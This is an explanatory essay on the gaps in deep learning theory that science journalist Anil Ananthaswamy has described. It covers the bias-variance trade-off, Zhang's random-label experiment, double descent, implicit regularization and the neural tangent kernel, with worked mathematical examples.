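# Anil Ananthaswamy on what deep learning theory does not explain

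## What Ananthaswamy says is unexplained, and the theory it conflicts with

Deep learning is the form of machine learning behind most current AI systems. It uses neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units linked by connections, and training sets the strength of each connection from examples. These networks work far better than researchers had reason to expect from the older mathematical theory of learning, and researchers still disagree about why. Anil Ananthaswamy, a science journalist, has described this gap for general readers in a book, magazine articles and interviews.

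Ananthaswamy trained in electronics and computer engineering and worked as a software engineer before becoming a journalist. He rose to deputy news editor of New Scientist and now freelances for Quanta Magazine and others. He recounts in *How Did We Get Here?* that he returned to programming in 2019, during a journalism fellowship at MIT, and built a small neural network.

Ananthaswamy discusses the subject most fully in the last chapter, "Terra Incognita", and the epilogue of *Why Machines Learn* (2024). According to the copyright page, parts of both first appeared in Quanta, and the chapter's error curves are adapted from Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist at the University of California, San Diego. Eleni (2025), a student reviewer, writes in *Why Machines Learn (Reflection: 6)* that the chapter opens with grokking (a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted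 its training data), then turns to the classical theory of model complexity and to double descent, in which test error falls a second time as models grow. The August 2025 paperback adds an afterword that, according to Penguin Random House (2025), covers the transformer (the network design behind large language models) and future directions for the technology.

Two of his Quanta articles cover the same subject: *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery of Deep Learning* (2021), on the resemblance between very wide networks and older methods called kernel machines, and *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024). He has also discussed it on three podcasts. The Machine Learning Street Talk episode *The Elegant Math Behind Machine Learning* (2024) includes a segment on double descent. The physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him in November 2025 for Mindscape's *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics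 of Neural Nets and AI*. He states his position most directly in Into the Impossible's *Are We Stuck With AI We Don't Understand?*, with the physicist Brian Keating. That conversation appears to date from late December 2025, because Keating mentions a "late December evening" and Ananthaswamy places the 2024 Nobel Prizes "last year".

Ananthaswamy told Keating that he thinks of an algorithm as the how and the mathematics behind it as the why, which is the sense of "why" in the book's title. His example of such an explanation is the perceptron, a single-layer network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. If a straight line can separate two classes of data (or a flat surface can, when each example has more than two measurements), the perceptron's training procedure will find one in a finite number of steps. The proof needs only basic linear algebra. No comparable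 guarantee covers the large networks now in use, so by that standard their success is unexplained. Even the perceptron proof guarantees only a line that separates the training examples, and doesn't show how well that line will classify new ones.

### Training error, test error and overfitting

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, they are mostly the strengths of the connections. Training error measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers on the examples used in training. Test error measures the same thing on examples that the researchers held back. A model generalizes if its test error is low.

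For a model f with parameters w and n training examples, a common measure of training error is the average squared miss:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent reduces this number step by step. It starts from random parameters, works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts them all a short distance in the direction that lowers the error most steeply:

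w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats, often many thousands of times. Most researchers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. This takes less computation and adds some randomness to the path.

The formula includes only training error, so it does not reward good predictions on new data. Training error and test error usually fall together at first. In the standard account that Ananthaswamy gives in his 2024 Quanta Magazine article, training error then keeps falling while test error begins to rise, because the model has started to fit accidents and noise in its examples. This is called overfitting, and researchers would typically stop training when it begins.

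### The bias-variance decomposition

Classical statistics explains overfitting by splitting test error into parts. The producers of Machine Learning Street Talk credit Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat with bringing this analysis to neural networks in 1992.

Suppose each measurement y equals a true value f(x) plus random noise ε, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Train the same kind of model on many different random samples of data. Call its prediction at x after one such training run g, and the average of those predictions over all samples ḡ. The miss on a new measurement is then

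y − g = ε + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

Squaring this and averaging gives three squared terms and some cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the new noise has no connection with the training sample and because g differs from its own average by zero on average. What remains is

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is f − ḡ, the difference between the true function and the average fitted model. Variance is the average squared difference between g and ḡ, which measures how much the fitted model changes from one sample to another. Noise is σ², the error that no model can remove.

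A small example shows how the terms trade off. The true curve is one full sine wave, y = sin(2πx), measured at ten evenly spaced positions from x = 0 to x = 1, each time with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 (σ² = 0.09). The three models are a straight line, a cubic and a degree-9 polynomial, each fitted to the ten points by least squares. The table gives average results over repeated draws of the noise, with test error calculated on fresh measurements at the same ten positions.

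| Model | Parameters | Training error | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.337 | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.373 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.133 |
| Degree 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 |

The straight line cannot follow the wave, so nearly all of its avoidable error is bias. The cubic follows the wave closely. The degree-9 polynomial has ten parameters for ten points, so it passes through every noisy point. Each added parameter fits some of the noise, which lowers training error by σ²/10, or 0.009, and raises the variance by the same amount. Training error therefore keeps falling down the table, while test error falls and then rises.

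The degree-9 curve does much worse between the measured positions. Halfway between the first two points, an error of 0.1 in the fifth measurement moves the curve by 0.33, and all ten noise terms together give it a variance of about 3.4. Its expected test error there is about 3.5, compared with 0.14 for the cubic.

This is the pattern behind the bias-variance trade-off, the classical claim that test error is lowest at a middle level of complexity. "You want to be in the middle", Belkin told Ananthaswamy for the 2021 Quanta Magazine article. The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for squared error with any model, including a neural network with billions of parameters. The trade-off is a further claim, and the only one in dispute, that once a model is rich enough, variance keeps growing faster than bias shrinks.

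### Where large networks depart from it

Neural networks routinely go past the point that the degree-9 polynomial reached. AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, and VGG had more than 130 million two years later. Ananthaswamy wrote in Quanta Magazine that such networks "have way too many parameters and should overfit", but do not. Belkin and colleagues describe the same conflict in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and classical bias variance trade-off* (2019). Practitioners train very rich models until they fit the training data exactly, which the classical view counts as overfitting, yet these models often get high accuracy on test data.

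A more formal version of the conflict uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which a family of models can reproduce every possible assignment of labels. A lecturer at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, notes that for a common type of network this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The theory then calls for many more training examples than parameters, but in practice there are many fewer. In slides for 2026, the lecturer still describes this contrast as a "first glimpse of a mystery".

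In the prologue to his book, Ananthaswamy writes that most of the mathematics of machine learning is simple, but that modern networks "seem to flout some of the fundamental ideas" of the field. He compares the situation to the early twentieth century, when experiments contradicted classical physics, and says that "we need something new".

The comparison is apt in that, in both cases, experiments produced results before theory could explain them. But it goes too far, because classical physics made definite predictions about particular experiments that turned out to be wrong, whereas the VC results concern the worst case. They imply that with too few examples, a learner will fail on *some* arrangement of data, but they leave open whether photographs of cats and dogs are arranged that way. A network that generalizes from few examples is therefore consistent with the theorems. It refutes the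 working rule that researchers had drawn from them, that a model with more parameters than examples is unlikely to generalize well.

If the polynomial in the example has degree 20 instead of 9, infinitely many curves pass through all ten points. Some swing wildly between the points, and others stay close to the sine wave. The number of parameters doesn't determine which curve a training method will produce, so the rule can't predict the test error.

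In the introduction to Into the Impossible, Keating refers to systems that succeed "for reasons we still don't understand". Ananthaswamy was more cautious. When Keating asked him for the least hand-wavy explanation of why overparameterized networks work, he replied that the mathematics was still being worked out and said, "I don't think there's any consensus at this point". Researchers had found by experiment that bigger networks did better, but no theory had predicted this.

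He did offer one possible explanation, implicit regularization, in which the training method steers the network towards simpler solutions. He described this as networks "pruning themselves", a loose description because a training method can favour a smooth curve over a jagged one and still leave every parameter in use. In 2021 he had reported an older proposal by the computer scientist Naftali Tishby, who argued that networks first fit their data and then discard irrelevant information. Other researchers found that this does not happen in all types of network.

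Some specialists think the mystery is overstated. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued this in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), objecting to the old habit of fearing complex models. Ananthaswamy concedes part of this. He told Keating that earlier papers on kernel methods contain hints of the same behaviour, but that nobody followed them up because everyone assumed overparameterization was a mistake. If so, the behaviour of very large models in general needs explaining, and neural networks are only the case that drew attention to it.

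### Training, generalization and content

Across these works, Ananthaswamy raises three questions that are easy to confuse: why training finds a good solution, why that solution generalizes, and what the network has learned.

The question about training arises because the error of a large network, plotted against all its parameters, has many hills and valleys, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point. It could therefore stop in a valley where the error is still high. Simon Du, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, told Ananthaswamy for the 2021 article that no existing theory guaranteed that widely used algorithms would avoid this, though proofs had by then appeared for idealized, extremely wide networks. Ananthaswamy himself suggested to Keating that the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which he likened to a drunkard's walk, helps the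 network escape bad valleys.

He also expressed doubt to Keating, and to Carroll on Mindscape, about whether these landscapes have a lowest point. That doubt is misplaced for overparameterized networks trained on squared error. Such a network can by definition fit every training example exactly, which brings its error to zero, the lowest value squared error can take. The doubt is more reasonable for the logarithmic error measure common in classification, which can keep getting closer to zero without reaching it. In either case, the real puzzle is how gradient descent gets so close to the bottom.

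Ananthaswamy began asking what a network's weights contain during his fellowship project at MIT, which tested whether a neural network could do what Johannes Kepler did with planetary observations. Kepler's few dozen data points were far too few, so Ananthaswamy wrote a simulation to generate more. The network learned to predict the planets' positions but could not produce a law. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that something close to Kepler's result might be present in the weights, but "how do we extract that out of that network?" Neel Nanda, a researcher he interviewed for the 2024 article, extracted what a small network had learned about one kind of arithmetic. Belkin called that kind of task "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do.

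Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a computer can find the degree-9 polynomial's lowest possible training error exactly by solving ten linear equations, and the polynomial's ten coefficients are a complete and readable record of what it has learned. Yet it predicts new points badly, and someone who had only the ten training points could not tell this from the successful fit or the coefficients.

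## Experiments on model size: random labels and double descent

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the same network, trained in the same way, can fit all its training examples and predict new ones either well or badly, depending on the training labels.

### The random-label experiment

The researchers used two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The researchers kept the training settings the same and, for the results below, turned off explicit regularization.

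| Network and data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.5% | 40.2% | 4.8% | 99.9% |

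With random labels, test error is necessarily no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 networks, with 1.4 to 1.7 million parameters each, memorized 50,000 random training labels almost perfectly and needed only moderately more training time. They could also fit images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were therefore learning from the correct labels and memorizing the wrong ones in the same training run.

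This is a problem for any explanation of generalization that depends only on a network's design and size, such as one based on the VC dimension, because design and size were the same in both runs. Explicit regularization doesn't explain generalization either. The usual techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, lowered Inception V3's test error on ImageNet from 40% to 22%, but even without them the network did far better than guessing.

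### Implicit regularization

Ananthaswamy described this experiment in Quanta Magazine in 2021. He wrote that Zhang's team wanted to know whether training in effect reduces the number of adjustable parameters, which would make networks incapable of overfitting. The team found that it does not, and Ananthaswamy concluded that "this kind of implicit regularization couldn't be the answer". Yet in his later conversation with Keating on Into the Impossible, he offered implicit regularization as a possible explanation.

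Both statements can be right. Training might limit what a network can fit, or it might leave that ability intact and still favour some fitting solutions over others. The random-label experiment rules out the first possibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) explains that if training confined networks to a simple class of models, training error on the random labels would have been high. The experiment does not show whether training favours some solutions among those that fit equally well.

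A model with two weights shows how such a preference can arise without anyone adding it. Suppose the model's prediction is w₁ + w₂, and the only training example has the answer 2. The weights (1, 1), (10, −8) and infinitely many other pairs fit it exactly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1), because the slope is the same for both weights and each step changes them equally. This is the fitting pair with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the answer were wrongly recorded as 2,000, gradient descent would fit that too, at (1,000, 1,000), so the preference for a small norm does not prevent the model from fitting a bad label. Zhang's team made the same argument for linear models with any number of weights.

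Ananthaswamy's description of networks "pruning themselves" fits the experiment only if the amount of pruning depends on the data. If a network pruned itself as much on random labels as on labels that follow a simple rule, it could not have memorized the random ones. It could instead end up with a simple rule when the labels follow one and a complicated rule when they are random.

A small norm is at best part of the explanation. Zhang's team used the minimum-norm solution of a simpler model to fit a collection of handwritten digits exactly, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images cut the error to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

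There is also evidence that networks learn something about the images while they memorize the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments that trained networks first on random labels and then on new images with real ones. The first stage helped the second under some conditions and hurt it under others.

### Double descent in experiments

If training favours simple solutions, extra parameters could help by making simpler solutions available. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, the preprint of their 2019 paper). They increased the size of several kinds of model well past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit all its training data.

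Their clearest case is a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits and, when many sets of output weights fit the data, chose the set with the smallest norm. As they added random features, test error fell and then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features. At that point the model could first fit every training example, but it was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell.

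The team reported the same shape for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This evidence is weaker because the training procedure changed at the threshold. Each network below it started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from random weights. The team reused weights so that training error would fall steadily as the networks grew, but this also sharpened the peak. When all the networks started from random weights, the results varied more and the peak was smaller, though the team considered double descent "still clearly discernible".

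*Deep Double Descent* (2019), by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues at Harvard and OpenAI, provided better evidence by using the same procedure for networks of every size. The researchers varied the width of ResNet18, a common image network, and randomized 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Test error peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. With no added label noise, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It also peaked for transformers trained to translate.

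The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters. Nakkiran's team defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error. They proposed that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training increases effective model complexity, so a second descent should also appear over time. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels randomized, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during training. In a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data, the error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop early. In small networks, the error fell throughout training.

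More training data can also make a network perform worse. A network must be larger to fit more examples, so adding data can move it from well past the threshold back to the peak. In German-to-English translation, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Image networks near the threshold did not improve with four times as many images.

These effects were strongest when the researchers added wrong labels, and most of them disappeared when training stopped at the best moment. ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 were an exception and still showed a peak. The team found no case in which more data hurt a network whose training stopped at the best moment.

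### A worked example: linear regression

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact formula for test error in linear regression. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, each with 1,000 independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The target is an equally weighted sum of all the features, with a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 0.04. The model uses p randomly chosen features and takes the minimum-norm solution when many solutions fit the training data.

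Let S be the signal in the features used, which here is p/1,000, and let U = 1 − S be the signal in the rest. For p up to n − 2,

expected test error = (U + 0.04)(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

and from p = n + 2,

expected test error = S(1 − n/p) + (U + 0.04)(1 + n/(p − n − 1))

Between these ranges, at 99, 100 and 101 features, the expected error is infinite.

| Features used, p | Signal used, S | Signal left out, U | Test error |
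|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10.45 |
| 110 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 11.27 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

The signal in the missing features acts as additional noise in the fit, and U + 0.04 is the combined size of the two. The factor multiplying this sum reaches 11 at 90 features, because 100 examples barely determine 90 weights. Close to the threshold, there is almost no choice of solution, and fitting the noise requires very large weights. Past the threshold, many solutions fit, and the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise thinly over all the features, so the factor falls from about 12 at 110 features to 1.11 at 1,000.

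The term S(1 − n/p) is the error from having too few examples. With 1,000 features, 100 examples determine only a tenth of the directions for the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in the others. It therefore misses nine-tenths of the signal, which accounts for 0.90 of the final error of 0.94. The largest model is the best in the table, but only slightly better than using no features and predicting zero every time.

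Error rises from the first feature, without the initial dip of the usual double descent curve, because each feature is so weak. Adding the first one reduces U + 0.04 by about 0.1% but raises the multiplying factor by 1%. The dip appears if the features differ in strength and the model takes the strongest first. For example, if the jth feature's share of the signal is proportional to 1/j², the same formula gives an error of 0.085 with 26 features. With all 1,000 the error is 0.94, so in this case the second descent ends far above the low point of the first. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this selection "prescient" because it requires knowing in advance which features matter.

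More data can also increase the error here. With 110 equal features, the expected error rises from 1.78 with 50 examples to 11.27 with 100. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect in detail.

Nakkiran's team believed that similar mechanisms may operate in deep networks, but said that fully understanding them was an open question. The regression formula describes only the final solution, so it does not by itself explain the second descent over training time.

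### How much of this is still a mystery?

Since double descent appears in linear regression, it may not need a special theory of neural networks. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in such simpler models it does not contradict the classical U-shaped curve. They re-examined an experiment in which Belkin's team found double descent in decision trees, which predict by applying a branching series of tests. Belkin's team enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately, and neither produced a second descent. They could also move or remove the peak by changing when they switched from enlarging the tree to adding more trees.

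Linear regression has no such visible switch, but Curth and colleagues proved that past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. Adding features improves these combinations without increasing the number of weights to fit. So they counted *effective* parameters, based on how the model forms its predictions for new inputs, and the double descent curves became U-shaped.

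In the regression example, one such count of effective parameters is n times the factor by which noise passes into new predictions. That factor is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. This gives about 25 effective parameters for the model with 20 features, 1,000 for 90 features, 1,111 for 110, 101 for 200 and only 11 for 1,000. When the models are ordered by this count, starting with the one that has no features, the errors are 1.04, 0.94, 1.28, 1.79, 10.45 and 11.27, so the error dips once and then rises. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the approach to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and gives evidence that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions.

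This preserves the classical curve but leaves much of Ananthaswamy's question open. People who build networks choose the raw number of parameters and can measure the effective number only after training. They would still want to know why a larger network ends up with a simpler function.

Wilson, who made his case on Machine Learning Street Talk, answers this more directly in a paper of the same title. He recommends very flexible models with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't exclude complicated ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise, much as Zhang's networks did.

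Wilson also argues that decades-old mathematics covers such models. Give every possible model a weight P before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, for an error measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the weights P favour models with short descriptions, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69C for a model that compresses to C bits. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to about 1,400 bits is guaranteed a test error within ten percentage points of its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes generally needs at least 166,000 bits, the amount of information in the labels. The square root in the bound is then greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound can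 therefore distinguish real labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot.

Such a short description is hard to find. Zhang's small Inception network, stored in the ordinary way, takes up about 53 million bits, far too many for a useful guarantee. In earlier work, Wilson and colleagues used heavy compression to prove a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This is strong evidence against the claim that no existing theory can cover overparameterized networks. But the bound applies to a network after training, and does not explain why training produced one that compresses so well. Wilson calls the stronger bias of larger models toward compressible solutions a "fascinating open question".

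Researchers also disagree about where the preference comes from. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a belief that double descent results from the training algorithm, and calls identifying what the algorithm minimizes "a challenging puzzle". Wilson thinks the algorithm is less important. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training error, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. He thinks this is because, in large networks, solutions that generalize take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that overfit. If he is right, implicit regularization in the strict sense, meaning regularization that comes from the training method, helps but is not necessary.

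*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) provides some supporting evidence, using a measure called effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. Among models with almost no training error, this measure closely tracked test error, even though the researchers calculated it from training data alone.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) question how much double descent matters, and cite Ananthaswamy as a sign that such puzzles now interest the public. They point out that the effect generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, possibly because ordinary training includes enough regularization to remove it. They see little value in explaining double descent for its own sake, and would use it to test broader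 theories of how networks learn.

Their criticism is convincing for the peak, which practitioners can usually avoid. It is weaker for the region beyond the peak, where a model fits its training data exactly and still predicts well. In Zhang's experiment, the small Inception network fitted every CIFAR-10 training image without explicit regularization and classified about 86% of new images correctly. That result needs explaining whether or not a smaller network would have done worse.

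## Mathematical theory: kernel machines and infinitely wide networks

In a 2021 Quanta Magazine article, Ananthaswamy reported on an attempt to explain why a network that fits its training data exactly can still predict well. Researchers had proved that certain idealized networks are equivalent to kernel machines, an older kind of model with much simpler mathematics. The article omits the equations, which show how much of the puzzle the equivalence solves.

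### The kernel trick

On Mindscape, Ananthaswamy gave the example of red dots clustered around the origin and green dots in a ring around them. No straight line can separate the colours. Adding a third coordinate, x₁² + x₂², lifts the green dots above the red ones, so a flat surface can separate them.

Extra coordinates normally require extra computation, but many methods for finding the surface need only the dot products between examples in the larger space, and a kernel function calculates these from the original coordinates. One such function is k(x, z) = (x·z)². For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), x·z is 5, so k is 25. The same result comes from giving each point the three features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), which turns x into (1, 2√2, 4) and z into (9, 3√2, 1), and taking the dot product, 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. These features can separate the ring because the first and third add up to x₁² + x₂².

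For an image of 100 pixels, the same kernel corresponds to 5,050 features but needs only about 100 multiplications. Some kernels, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, correspond to infinitely many features.

A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Training sets only the weights aᵢ. With squared error, this means solving n linear equations for n examples, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Support vector machines, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik developed at Bell Labs, are the best-known kernel machines. They dominated machine learning until AlexNet's success in 2012.

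### Infinitely wide networks before training

The first link between kernel machines and neural networks concerned untrained networks. In 1994, Radford Neal studied a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. If these are independent and suitably scaled, the sum approaches a normal distribution as the layer widens, by the central limit theorem. The outputs for any set of inputs become jointly normal, so the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The kernel is the covariance of this process, which measures how closely the outputs for two inputs vary together, although Ananthaswamy calls the process itself a kernel function.

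In 2017 two groups, one of them including Yasaman Bahri of Google, extended this to networks with many hidden layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the rule for computing the covariance layer by layer:

Σ₁(x, x′) = x·x′/n₀ + β²

Σₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(u′)] + β²

Here n₀ is the number of inputs, β sets the size of the constant terms, σ is the function each unit applies, and u and u′ are normal variables with covariance Σₗ.

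With this covariance, standard formulas compute exact predictions from training data without building a network. The predictions are the average over random networks that fit the data. Practitioners instead train networks by gradient descent, which this result did not yet describe.

### The neural tangent kernel

Several groups took that step in 2018. The derivation starts with the error on each training example, rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ, and the total L = ½Σrᵢ². (The ½, and the missing division by n, affect only the speed of training.) If the steps of gradient descent are extremely small, the weights change continuously:

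dw/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how the output for example j responds to each weight. By the chain rule, the error on example i changes at the rate

drᵢ/dt = ∇f(xᵢ)·dw/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

or, for all the errors together, dr/dt = −Kr. The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how far a weight change that corrects one example also moves the prediction for another.

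The equation holds for a network of any width, but K usually changes along with the weights. If K stays fixed and is *positive definite*, meaning that rᵀKr is above zero for every non-zero r, the sum of squared errors shrinks exponentially to zero. This is because the sum changes at the rate −2rᵀKr, which is at most −2λ times the sum, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. K can be positive definite only if the network has at least as many weights as training examples, so overparameterization helps.

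Take two examples with K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and starting errors (1, 0). The part of the error that both examples share shrinks as e^(−3t), and the difference between them shrinks as e^(−t), which gives

r(t) = ½e^(−3t)(1, 1) + ½e^(−t)(1, −1)

| Time | Error on example 1 | Error on example 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.19 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.16 | 0.069 |
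| 2 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.003 | −0.003 | 0.00002 |

The second example starts with no error but develops one, because correcting the first example's prediction also changes the second's. Both errors then shrink to zero. If K were [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which is not positive definite, every weight change would move both predictions equally, and the errors would stop at (0.5, −0.5).

K barely changes during training when the network is very wide, because each weight moves very little. Suppose a layer has m units and the network divides its output by √m. Each weight then affects the output by roughly 1/√m. If all the weights move by about 1/√m in helpful directions, the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With a million units, each weight has to move by only about a thousandth, which is too little to change the gradients much. Jacot and colleagues proved that K does not change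 at all during training in the infinite limit. It depends on the network's depth, the function σ and the scale of the starting weights, but not on the training labels.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent converges for a network of finite width. The network has one hidden layer, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Training starts from random weights, uses squared error and adjusts only the first layer. The proof requires that no training input be a multiple of another and that the width be at least on the order of n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 1,000 training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, so the theorem covers only networks far wider than any in use.

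Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required network size to practical levels. They proved that the number of parameters in a deep network needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples.

### The loss landscape

Ananthaswamy told Carroll, and later Keating on Into the Impossible, that the error surfaces of large networks might have no lowest point, or global minimum, and that they are not convex, or bowl-shaped. Neither property implies the other. The function (w² − 1)² is not convex, yet it reaches its lowest value at both 1 and −1, while e^(−w) is convex and has no lowest point. For the networks in Du's theorem, gradient descent reaches the global minimum even though the error is a non-convex function of the weights. The squared error is a convex function of the network's outputs, and a fixed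 positive definite K ensures that training reaches the minimum. It is harder to establish whether a minimum exists when a network cannot match its target exactly. *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses* (2021) examines such questions for error measured over a continuous range of inputs.

### Why convergence does not explain generalization

In the introduction to his Quanta article, Ananthaswamy writes that researchers are learning why networks "converge during training to solutions that generalize well to unseen data". The proofs establish convergence but not good generalization. The kernel K depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so the guarantee of zero training error holds for the random labels in Zhang's experiment as well as for the true ones.

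The same mathematics does show what the network will predict for a new input x. Its output changes at the rate −Σ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, so with a fixed K the final prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀ is the untrained network, whose outputs on the training examples make up the vector f₀ in the last bracket, and k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples. In the two-example case, a new input with a similarity of 1.5 to each example ends up with its prediction lowered by 0.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true answer for that input, about which the proof assumes nothing.

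The formula is that of a kernel machine fitted without regularization. Its solution is the smallest change to the starting function that fits the data, as measured by the kernel's norm. This is a precise form of implicit regularization, but it helps only if the kernel's measure of similarity suits the task. The network also learns some patterns sooner than others. When Jacot's team analysed 512 handwritten digits, the strongest pattern had an eigenvalue of 0.0457 and the next 0.00108, so a wide network would learn the first about 40 times faster. But the first pattern was almost the same for every digit, so it was little help in telling them apart.

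Belkin thought that kernels could still explain generalization. He compared a neural network to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which it is hard to tell which part matters, and hoped that the simpler kernel machines would "isolate the engine of what's going on". He said a complete equivalence between the two would "change the whole game". Zhang was less convinced, because practical networks have finite width and their weights can change a great deal during training. He also admitted he hoped kernels were not the answer, since it would be less interesting if the old theory were enough.

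### Fitting noise without harm

Belkin based part of his case on experiments. Belkin, Ma and Mandal reported in *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) that kernel machines can also fit noisy training data exactly and still predict accurately. Kernel machines have no hidden layers to train and no bad local minima, so the effect requires neither.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in the simplest case, the minimum-norm solution of a linear regression. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data in different directions, from strongest to weakest. They define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

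rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with sums over i > k

Let k* be the first k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of n. Overfitting is *benign*, meaning that test error approaches the best possible, if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all approach zero as n grows. This requires few strong directions, and far more weak directions than training examples.

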